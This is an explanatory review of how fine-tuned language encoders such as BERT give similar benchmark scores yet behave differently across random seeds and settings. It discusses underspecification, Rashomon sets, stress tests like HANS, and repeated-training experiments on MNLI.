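# Sensitivity of fine-tuned language encoders to pretraining and hyperparameters, and what underspecification implies for evaluation

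## Language encoders, fine-tuning and test scores

A language encoder is a model that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can classify, compare or search. The models behind chatbots, by contrast, write text. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. Companies still use encoders to search, classify documents and recognize names in text because they offer a good balance of quality, speed and cost, as *moBERTo* (2026) notes in presenting a Portuguese encoder.

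Engineers build a fine-tuned language encoder in two stages. They pretrain the encoder on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Each stage involves some settings that engineers choose and some that are random. Repeating a stage with different random choices often gives a model with about the same score on the standard test, but the two models can behave quite differently on texts unlike those in the test. The usual explanation is underspecification, meaning that a training pipeline can return many models with equally good test scores.

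### From a sentence pair to a label

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) studies 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. One example in the paper pairs the premise "You outwitted me" with the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me", for which the correct label is contradiction.

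BERT's tokenizer cuts both sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It puts a special marker at the front and a separator between the sentences. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one each for the token, its position, and its sentence. Devlin, Chang and colleagues described two models in *BERT* (2018): BERT-base, which has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large, which has 24 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens, to the left and to the right, so the vector for the second "outwitted" comes to depend on "never" and on the premise.

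After the last layer, BERT's classification set-up keeps only the vector at the front marker. This pooled vector, $c$, serves as the sentence embedding, the single vector by which an encoder represents a whole text (in this case the pair). On top of it sits the classifier head, a small layer that engineers add for fine-tuning. It multiplies $c$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per label and turns the three resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one:

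$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wc)$$

The model outputs the label with the highest probability. For three labels, $W$ has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, while the encoder below it has 110 million.

In search, running the encoder on every query paired with every document would take too much computation, so engineers encode each text separately and then compare the embeddings. They usually use cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), Reimers and Gurevych tried three ways of pooling the token vectors into one: taking the vector at the front marker, averaging all the vectors, or taking the largest value in each dimension. They used the average by default. They also fine-tuned the encoder for this purpose, with good reason, since Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the front marker's vector is not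 a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining needs no labels, because the words to be predicted come from the text itself. For BERT, the software picks 15% of the tokens at random and trains the encoder to predict them from the words on both sides. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a blank and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. If it picks the last word of "my dog is hairy", the input will usually end in a blank and occasionally read "my dog is apple", but the target is always "hairy". Since any ordinary-looking word may be a replacement, the encoder has to compute an informative vector for every token and not only for the blanks. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text.

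Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and a classifier head with random weights. Training lowers the loss $-\log p_y$ on labelled examples, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It adjusts all the weights in both the encoder and the head, so the embeddings change as well as how the head classifies them. The table lists the choices that Devlin and colleagues made or recommended at each stage. A batch is the group of examples used for one adjustment of the weights, the learning rate scales the size of that adjustment, and an epoch is one pass through the data.

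| Choice | Pretraining BERT | Fine-tuning BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia | Labelled examples of one task |
| Length of training | 1,000,000 steps, about 40 epochs | 2, 3 or 4 epochs |
| Batch size | 256 sequences | 16 or 32 examples |
| Learning rate | Peak of 0.0001 | 0.00002, 0.00003 or 0.00005 |
| What the random seed fixes | Encoder's initial weights, order of the texts, which tokens to hide | Head's initial weights, order of the examples |

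The fine-tuning column alone allows 18 combinations of settings for a single seed. Devlin and colleagues suggested trying them all and keeping the model that did best on a development set, which is labelled data set aside for such choices. They found that datasets of more than 100,000 examples were much less sensitive to the settings than small ones. BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times, each time with a new order of examples and new initial weights in the head, and again kept the best model. They therefore knew about sensitivity to the seed from the beginning, and treated it as a practical problem to work around.

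### Encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

BERT is no longer the best encoder, though plenty of software still runs on it. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, were surprised by how often production systems relied on the original BERT, and released ModernBERT to replace it. They trained ModernBERT on 2 trillion tokens, hid 30% of tokens instead of 15%, dropped the passage-order objective, and raised the longest input from 512 tokens to 8,192. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish encoder, describes this design as the de facto basis for language-specific encoders, and a successor, mmBERT, extends it to more than 1,800 languages. For sentence embeddings, encoders now compete with models adapted from text generators. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) introduced three, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Google's *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) and *EmbeddingGemma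 2* (2026) are smaller ones. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, traced most of the generators' advantage to their much larger pretraining. When both kinds started from scratch on the same data, the encoder did better on average. Small encoders also remain popular. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, counted 255 million downloads for one of them in a July 2026 snapshot, more than for any other model on Hugging Face.

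BERT is nevertheless the main subject of the repeated-training experiments. It suits them well because its weights are public and a fine-tuning run takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, so a research group can do a hundred. ModernBERT and its relatives keep BERT's two training stages, hidden-word objective, and added head, so the same random choices enter at the same points. The effect of those choices in the newer encoders has to be measured separately.

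### GLUE, MNLI and STS-B

Most of the test scores for encoders come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which assembles nine English tasks from existing datasets, with training sets of 634 to 393,000 examples, and averages the results into a single score. The strongest models have little room left to improve on GLUE, but Warner and colleagues still call it the standard benchmark for encoders. In their comparison, as cited in *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), BERT-base scores 84.7, RoBERTa-base (BERT's design with more training data) 86.4, and the later DeBERTaV3-base 88.1.

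An encoder with a higher GLUE score can still be worse at other tasks. When Warner's team fine-tuned the same models for search, DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on the BEIR search benchmark, while BERT-base scored 38.9. Shtopko and colleagues attribute this to DeBERTaV3's pretraining objective. The model learned to detect which tokens a second model had swapped, which doesn't require its last layer to preserve what each token was.

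MNLI, the source of the "outwitted" pair, is the largest GLUE task. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. For each premise, a paid annotator wrote one sentence that was definitely correct (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction), producing 433,000 pairs in all. Four more people then labelled each test and development pair. Individual labels agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time, so some of a model's measured errors are on pairs that people also label differently.

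In STS-B, models rate how similar two sentences are instead of assigning them to a category. Its 8,628 sentence pairs (*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, 2024) come from yearly contests between 2012 and 2017. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the scale, which runs from 0 for completely dissimilar to 5 for equivalent. For example, "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" are rated 5. "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" are rated 1 because they share only a topic. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the human ratings.

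### What a held-out test guarantees

A held-out test consists of examples that come from the same distribution as the training data but played no part in training. Write $P$ for that distribution, $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for the penalty on a single answer, for instance 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The test estimates the expected penalty, or risk:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

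The estimate can be quite precise. MNLI's development set for the training genres has 9,815 usable pairs, and researchers often treat it as the held-out test because the official test labels are secret. For a model with 84% accuracy, that many pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. The margin holds only if nobody used the same pairs to choose the settings or the seed. Anyone who keeps the best of many runs on a development set should expect a slightly lower score on fresh data.

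*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as guaranteeing a model's aggregate performance on future data from $P$. Because the guarantee is aggregate, a model can fail on every example of some rare type and its score will barely drop. The guarantee also covers only data from $P$, so it no longer holds once users send a different kind of text, even if the task is the same and people would find the new texts just as easy.

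### Stress tests

Researchers use stress tests to learn about the inputs that this guarantee leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds. One kind, the stratified test, divides an ordinary test set by some feature and compares scores across the parts. MNLI is easy to divide this way because its examples are labeled by genre. Williams and colleagues trained a pre-BERT neural network that had 72.2% accuracy overall, but 74.8% on government documents and 67.9% on articles from the magazine *Slate*.

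The examples in a shifted test come from a distribution that differs from the training data in a known way. MNLI includes a mild shifted test, because Williams's group kept five of the ten genres out of the training set. BERT-base scores 84.6% on the genres it trained on and 83.4% on the others. Other researchers have made harsher versions by adding spelling errors to MNLI sentences.

A contrastive test changes one detail of an individual example and measures how much the model's output changes. D'Amour and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on STS-B by measuring the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", then subtracting the second score from the first. The expected difference is zero for a model that doesn't associate the profession with a gender.

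The stress test that matters most for the experiments on BERT is HANS, a shifted test for natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed it to expose three shortcuts, rules that work on the training distribution but are not the rule that inference requires:

- Lexical overlap: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".
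- Subsequence: assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

HANS has 10,000 template-built sentence pairs for each shortcut. The shortcut gives the right answer for the half labeled entailment and the wrong answer for the half labeled non-entailment. A model that always follows the shortcuts gets 50% overall, the same as guessing between the two labels, so the informative figure is its accuracy on the non-entailment half. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI did well on MNLI's own test but far below chance on that half. Its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer"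 and "The lawyer called the judge".

MNLI's own test could hardly have revealed this. McCoy and colleagues searched the training set for pairs to which the lexical overlap rule applies, and found 2,158 where it gives the right label and 261 where it gives the wrong one. The counterexamples make up about one in 1,500 training pairs. At that rate, the development set would contain six or seven, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points, about a tenth of the test's margin of error. Even the 261 are weaker evidence against the rule than they look, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those by adding a second shortcut about negation. BERT's design does not seem to be the main obstacle, since the failures became less severe when McCoy's team added examples like those in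 HANS to the training set.

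## The theory of underspecification

The failures on HANS came from a single fine-tuned BERT. A second model trained on the same data and reaching the same MNLI score might or might not have failed in the same way. D'Amour et al. argue that nothing in an ordinary training procedure favours one outcome over the other.

### From the pipeline to an arbitrary choice

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. For a fine-tuned encoder, this includes the pretrained weights, labelled examples, hyperparameters, seeds and held-out test. The pipeline searches a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, here every function that BERT and its classifier head can compute with some setting of their weights, for one with low risk $R_P(f)$ on the training distribution. The held-out test checks only that risk.

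Write $R^*$ for the lowest risk that any model in the class achieves. The near-optimal set contains every model whose risk lies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$\mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le R^* + \varepsilon \,\}$$

A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many different near-optimal models. BERT-base has hundreds of times as many weights as MNLI has training pairs, so many settings of the weights probably do well. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) points out that even when a single best model exists in principle, random initial weights and early stopping lead different runs to different near-optimal models.

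The argument's second premise is that some members of the set behave differently on texts that are rare or absent under $P$. This premise is needed because models can differ internally and still behave identically. For example, an engineer could reorder the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors, rearrange the weights to match, and get a model that gives the same output for every text. If the premise is true, the held-out test gives no reason to prefer one of these members, yet the pipeline returns only one. Which one it returns may depend on the initial weights, the order of the examples or even the hardware. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The set may well contain a model that meets all the requirements, but nothing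 ensures that the pipeline returns it.

To check the second premise, D'Amour's team trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in random seed. All fifty had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied orders of magnitude more on some sets of blurred or pixelated photographs. The team saw a similar pattern in models built on BERT and in eye-disease detectors tested on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

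The choice within the set is arbitrary, in that nobody makes it for its effect on the model's behaviour, but it can still be systematic. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) used three optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) to train neural networks to forecast the volatility of American shares. They gave pairs of optimizers the same initial weights and order of examples. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the two models' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs of either optimizer alone. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the two models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. An experimenter who changes only the seed therefore explores only part of the near-optimal set, and D'Amour and colleagues call their own exploration conservative.

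### Two rules that agree on 99% of cases

Two models can have similar scores but behave very differently. Suppose a simplified inference test has 10,000 sentence pairs and two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Model A follows the lexical overlap rule, and model B labels each pair according to who did what to whom. The two rules give the same answer on 9,900 pairs and opposite answers on the other 100, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" paired with "The doctor paid the actor".

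On the 9,900 pairs the models make exactly the same mistakes, so the whole difference in their scores comes from the remaining 100. On each of those, one model is right and the other is wrong. If B is right every time, it scores 1 percentage point higher. If some of the annotators' labels are mistaken and B matches only 70 of the 100, its lead shrinks to 0.4 points. More generally, let $d$ be the share of test cases on which the models disagree, and $a$ the share of those on which B is right:

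$$\text{accuracy}(B) - \text{accuracy}(A) = d\,(2a - 1)$$

The lead is at most $d$. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit for any two classifiers, showing that their accuracies on a dataset differ by at most the fraction of examples on which they disagree.

The same limit allows a much larger difference when disagreement cases are common. In a stress test where they make up half the pairs, as overlap counterexamples do in HANS, B's lead can grow from 1 point to 50 although neither model has changed. On the disagreement cases alone, one model gets 100% and the other gets 0%. An engineer with both models could have spotted this difference on the held-out test by comparing their answers pair by pair. But most engineers have only the model they trained, and at MNLI's actual rate of counterexamples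 they would have only a handful of pairs to examine.

The example also shows how random initial weights can affect a model's answers. Let $c_1$ be the overlap rule's answer and $c_2$ the grammatical rule's answer, each +1 for entailment and −1 for non-entailment. A simple model computes $s = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2$ and uses the sign of $s$ as its label. When the rules agree, $s = (w_1 + w_2)\,c_1$, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting weights, then changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its random initial value. When the rules disagree, $s = (w_1 - w_2)\,c_1$, so the sign of that difference determines which rule the model follows.

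If 1% of the training examples are disagreement cases, they push the difference towards the correct rule, but only weakly, and fine-tuning lasts only a few epochs. A real encoder has no such simple pair of weights, and pretraining has already taught it some grammar, so the seed may matter much less than it does here.

### When the best-scoring model uses the shortcut

Some models fail stress tests because the training distribution rewards a shortcut, which is a structural failure. D'Amour's group gives the example of ink markings in medical images. Suppose doctors tend to mark the skin beside a lesion that worries them. A model that treats ink as a sign of cancer will then do better on held-out photographs from the same clinics than a model that looks only at the lesion, but it will do badly wherever doctors don't use ink. The best-scoring model must use the shortcut, and with a small enough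 tolerance, every model in the near-optimal set does too. When the cause is underspecification, the set contains some models that use the shortcut and others that don't, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

Retraining with another seed cannot fix a structural failure. A team has to change the data or the objective, and should expect to lose some held-out accuracy because the model will no longer use a cue that helps on the held-out test. If the failure comes from underspecification instead, the set of models with equally good held-out scores already includes one without the fault.

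BERT's failure on HANS does not look structural. MNLI contains a few counterexamples to the overlap rule, and a model that handled the grammar correctly could get those right without losing accuracy on other examples. It should therefore score slightly higher on MNLI than a model that uses the shortcut.

A few more runs might still not produce such a model. Training might lead to the shortcut nearly every time because the shortcut is easier to learn, even though the set contains better models. A hundred runs that all failed in the same way would therefore not prove that the failure was structural. But if some runs pass the stress test with the same held-out score as the others, the data did not force the failure.

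### An epidemic with two possible peaks

Even a small model that isn't a neural network can be underspecified. D'Amour et al. show this with the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$). Its two unknown parameters are $\beta$, the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease when everyone else is susceptible, and $D$, the average number of days a person stays infectious.

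$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{SI}{N} - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

At the beginning almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day. Early case counts determine that difference, but any pair of $\beta$ and $D$ that produces it fits them.

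The height of the peak depends on something else. Infections stop rising when $dI/dt = 0$, which happens when $S/N = 1/(\beta D)$. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

The early data determine $\beta - 1/D$, but the peak depends on $\beta D$. The table shows this for two diseases that look the same in the first weeks.

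| | Long illness | Short illness |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| $D$, days | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth, $\beta - 1/D$ | 0.2 per day | 0.2 per day |
| Early doubling time | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| $\beta D$ | 3 | 1.4 |
| Population infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |
| Population infected by the end | 94% | 51% |

A health service that planned for the forecast in the wrong column would have far too many beds or far too few. D'Amour et al. fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, and their forecast for the rest of the epidemic depended on the starting guess, just as $w_1 - w_2$ depended on the starting guess for the two rules.

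More case counts from the same weeks would help very little. By the time 1% of the population has caught the disease, growth has slowed to 0.197 per day in one case and 0.193 in the other, a gap that ordinary noise in the counts would hide. At 10%, the rates are 0.17 and 0.13, and the difference becomes visible. Doctors could tell the two cases apart much earlier by timing how long patients stay infectious, because $D$ and the growth rate together give $\beta$. *Why are there many equally good models?* states the general rule that removing this kind of multiplicity requires a different type of data or an additional assumption, rather than more data of the same type. For an inference model, the equivalent of timing patients would be collecting sentence pairs on which the overlap rule and the grammar give different answers.

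### The random-feature theorem

The SIR model is underspecified because the early weeks of an epidemic are uninformative. Neural networks have a further source of underspecification, since they usually have more weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed this case mathematically in a random-feature model, a two-layer network in which only the second layer learns:

$$f_W(x) = \tau^\top \sigma(Wx)$$

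The matrix $W$ holds the first layer's weights, which the pipeline draws at random and never changes, so the choice of $W$ corresponds to the choice of seed. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and fixed, and $\tau$ holds the weights that the pipeline trains. When there are more features than training examples, infinitely many choices of $\tau$ fit the examples perfectly, and the pipeline picks the one with the smallest norm (the shortest vector).

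Two models with independently drawn first layers have nearly the same risk on the training distribution. D'Amour et al. constructed a shift against one of them by adding the same vector, chosen using that model's $W$, to every input. The shift roughly tripled the targeted model's risk and affected the other model far less. The models therefore have different weak points, which no test on the training distribution could locate.

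The result rests on strong assumptions: the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the correct answer is a linear function of the input, and the numbers of dimensions, features and examples all grow towards infinity in fixed proportions. The team sketches parts of the derivation without proving them in full. The theorem establishes that a damaging shift exists, but because that shift is built against one particular model, it does not show that users' texts would ever produce one.

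Two copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with the same encoder, whereas the theorem compares models whose first layers are drawn independently. The nearest equivalent to drawing a new $W$ is pretraining the encoder again with a new seed. If the theorem is informative about encoders, it suggests that models differ more between pretraining seeds than between fine-tuning seeds.

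### The Rashomon set

Long before language encoders were fine-tuned, statisticians had noticed that many different models can perform about equally well on the same data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman's simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. Of the roughly 140,000 possible choices, many generally come within 1% of the lowest error, and each suggests a different set of important variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data with new random initial weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

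Breiman worried mainly about interpretation, since a scientist who reads one of those regressions as an account of nature could be misled. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, adds that the effect makes it hard to automate decisions with a fitted model. Breiman suggested, as one remedy, combining many competing models, which can make the result more stable and more accurate. This would not necessarily help with shortcuts, because if most of the models follow the overlap rule, their majority vote will too.

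Later researchers formalized the effect as a set with a stated tolerance, called the Rashomon set, which is the near-optimal set defined above. Hsu and colleagues give 1% to 3% of accuracy as a typical tolerance. For some simple models, such as small decision trees, software can list every member of the set. Nobody can do that for BERT, so researchers sample the set by training repeatedly. The sample contains only models that their training procedure tends to reach.

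Whether a pipeline counts as underspecified depends on the tolerance. In the two-rule example, where B can lead by 1 point, a tolerance of half a point would exclude model A and a tolerance of 2 points would admit both. The tolerance can't sensibly be smaller than the smallest difference the test can detect. On MNLI, the overlap shortcut lowers accuracy by much less than the test's margin of error, so any enforceable tolerance would admit both models.

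### Small shifts and large ones

Hsu's group proved a theorem that seems at first to count against the underspecification argument. It says that the Rashomon set is stable when the distribution changes slightly. The theorem covers covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the correct label for each input stays the same. It measures the size of the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and

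$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

then every model within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best on the old distribution $P$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the new distribution $Q$.

The proof needs only a standard inequality, by which a divergence that small changes the probability of any event, and so the risk of any model, by at most $\varepsilon/4$. In the worst case, a model's risk rises by $\varepsilon/4$ while its best competitor's falls by $\varepsilon/4$, which widens the gap between them by $\varepsilon/2$. Hsu's group also proved a version for datasets, in which widening the tolerance by $2K/n$ is enough to keep every model in the set when $K$ of $n$ examples change. In their experiments with decision trees, more than 80% of the models remained in the set after the group altered 6% of the data.

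The theorem implies that a model with a good held-out score will stay close to the best available model when the data change slightly, so the score remains useful despite underspecification. A company whose customers' messages drift a little from one month to the next does not need to search for a new model. All the models may still get worse if the new messages are harder, because the guarantee is relative to the best model and not to a fixed accuracy.

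The permitted shift is very small, however. For a tolerance of 2 percentage points, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and the divergence must not exceed 0.00005. If half of the training texts are emails, the share of emails may rise to about 50.5%. If the overlap rule and the grammar disagree on 1% of pairs, that figure may rise to about 1.1%. A change from MNLI to HANS far exceeds the limit, because HANS's templates cannot produce most of the sentences in MNLI, and the divergence is infinite when $Q$ assigns zero probability to inputs that occur under $P$.

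The theorem also doesn't help anyone choose a model, since it gives the same guarantee for every model in the set. Models A and B could both stay near-optimal after a small shift and still give opposite answers on every disagreement case. A user whose message is one of those cases gets an answer that depends on which model the company deployed.

Hsu and colleagues see an advantage in this variety. If a model fails on some kind of input, its owner can switch to another near-optimal model instead of retraining. The limit on accuracy differences implies that the replacement can do better on those inputs only if it disagrees with the old model there. When Hsu's team attacked the best decision tree in a set, the trees whose predictions differed most from it were the most robust. To use the same defence with encoders, a company would need to train several and have a stress test on which they perform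 differently.

### Assumptions that cover larger shifts

No theorem can cover every large shift, because two models that agree on all the training data can disagree everywhere else. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, where the top-left pixel of every training image happens to be red. One model that fits the data perfectly classifies by the animal alone. Another does the same but reverses its answer if the pixel isn't red. The two models give opposite answers for every photograph with a yellow pixel in that corner.

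They trace the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 invented the word "grue" for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is as good evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. Calling "green" the simpler hypothesis doesn't fully answer Goodman, because "green" would be the more complicated one to someone who grew up with "grue" as a basic word.

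One of their theorems shows what it would cost to cover a larger shift with data alone. It uses a quantity $\rho$, which compares how often things happen under the training distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \inf_{E:\,Q(E)\ge\varepsilon} \frac{P(E)}{Q(E)}$$

Here $E$ ranges over all events with probability at least $\varepsilon$ under $Q$. A small $\rho$ means that some event that is fairly common in use was rare in training. Classical learning theory gives a formula for the number of training examples needed to guarantee that every model in a class that fits them perfectly has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on $P$. Aaronson and colleagues show that replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\rho$ in that formula gives the same guarantee on $Q$. This multiplies the required number of examples by at least $1/\rho$.

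For MNLI and HANS, one such event is drawing a pair that the overlap rule gets wrong. Such pairs make up half of HANS and about one in 1,500 of MNLI's training pairs, so $\rho$ is at most 1/750. Under this theorem, a guarantee for HANS would require at least 750 times as much training data as one for MNLI. If HANS contains kinds of sentences that never occur in MNLI, $\rho$ is zero and no amount of data is enough. Aaronson and colleagues say this is usual in the cases people care about. They also note that even the classical guarantee generally requires far more data than modern networks have.

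Their main results replace data with an assumption, namely that the correct rule depends on only a few of the available features and that the learner considers only rules of that kind. If a rule may use at most $k$ of $n$ features, the number of examples needed grows roughly as

$$\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ now measures how flexible the rules are once someone has picked the features. Every permitted rule that fits the training data then has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on any new distribution that matches the old one on the features used by that rule and by the correct rule. All the other features may change without limit. With $k = 1$, the rule that reverses its answer for a yellow pixel is no longer allowed, since it uses two features.

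This explains why engineers can ignore most changes in the world, but it offers little protection against the overlap shortcut. The shortcut is arguably simpler than the grammatical rule, so a preference for simplicity may favour it. HANS also changes the relation between overlap and grammar, so the two distributions don't match on the features that matter. To apply the guarantee to a fine-tuned encoder, engineers would first need to know which features it uses, and they usually run a stress test to find that out.

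### The size of the effect in real encoders

The formula for the two rules shows that the accuracy gap between two models on a new distribution depends on how often they disagree there and how often each is right when they do. Theory doesn't give either number for an encoder, so these results can't predict how much two copies of BERT will differ.

The size of the near-optimal set is a poor guide to how differently its models behave. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks on image and tabular data, changing one source of randomness at a time. Changing the initial weights often produced fewer near-optimal models than changing the order of the examples, but those models disagreed with each other more.

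For fine-tuned encoders, the effect could plausibly be small or large. All copies of an encoder start from the same pretrained weights, which may keep them close together. But each copy gets a new random head and sees very few examples that could separate a shortcut from the intended rule. To find out which matters more, researchers have to fine-tune the same encoder many times and compare the results.

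## Repeating fine-tuning with different random seeds

The single BERT model in the first HANS study got every subject-object swap wrong. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times to find out whether other runs would do the same.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The copies all started from the same pretrained encoder and trained for three epochs. They differed only in the random initial weights of the classifier head and the order of the training pairs. The team tested each copy on HANS and on the 9,815 MNLI development pairs, which it had not used to choose settings or models.

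The copies' accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526, and some of those 526 are arguably mislabeled in the dataset. A copy with 84% accuracy makes about 1,570 mistakes, so about a third of each copy's mistakes were shared by all the others.

The copies differed much more on HANS. The table shows their accuracy on eight of the dataset's fifteen kinds of non-entailment pair, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

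| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Lexical overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| Lexical overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
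| Lexical overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| Lexical overlap | The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 0% | 12% | 35% | 7 |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | 14% | 41% | 70% | 12 |
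| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | 2% | 17% | 42% | 8 |

McCoy's group divides HANS into six categories, one entailment and one non-entailment for each of three shortcuts, and found that accuracy was fairly stable across copies in five of them. Every copy scored at least 93% in all three entailment categories. On the non-entailment pairs, accuracy ranged from 1% to 14% for the subsequence shortcut and from 3% to 24% for the constituent shortcut, so nearly every copy failed in the same way. Only the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap varied widely, from 5% to 55%. The category averages hide some variation, since accuracy on the constituent non-entailment sentences with "unless" and similar words ranged from 14% to 70%.

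The copies seem to differ in how they handle the grammar of these sentences, because their lexical overlap scores on the entailment half stayed between 93% and 98%. A copy that did better on non-entailment pairs simply by answering "non-entailment" more often would have lost accuracy on that half.

The training data can't be what made some copies get all the swapped pairs wrong, because another copy labelled 66.2% of them correctly, and its MNLI score was within 1.2 points of every other copy's. Whether MNLI forces a model to use the overlap shortcut on passives remains open, because no copy got more than 4% of them right. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), which used the same set-up for another purpose, notes that fine-tuning for more than ten epochs instead of three significantly improves HANS scores, so at least some of the failure comes from the training recipe.

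McCoy and colleagues explain the variation much as the underspecification argument does. To reduce it, they suggest models with a stronger built-in preference for the right kind of rule and training data that covers more kinds of sentences.

### Eight models and fifteen test sets

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) ran fewer repetitions on many more models and tests. They trained eight models ten times each: two networks that predate BERT, and the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a relative of BERT with a different pretraining objective). The training data combined MNLI with SNLI, an older inference dataset. They tested every model on three standard test sets and twelve stress tests.

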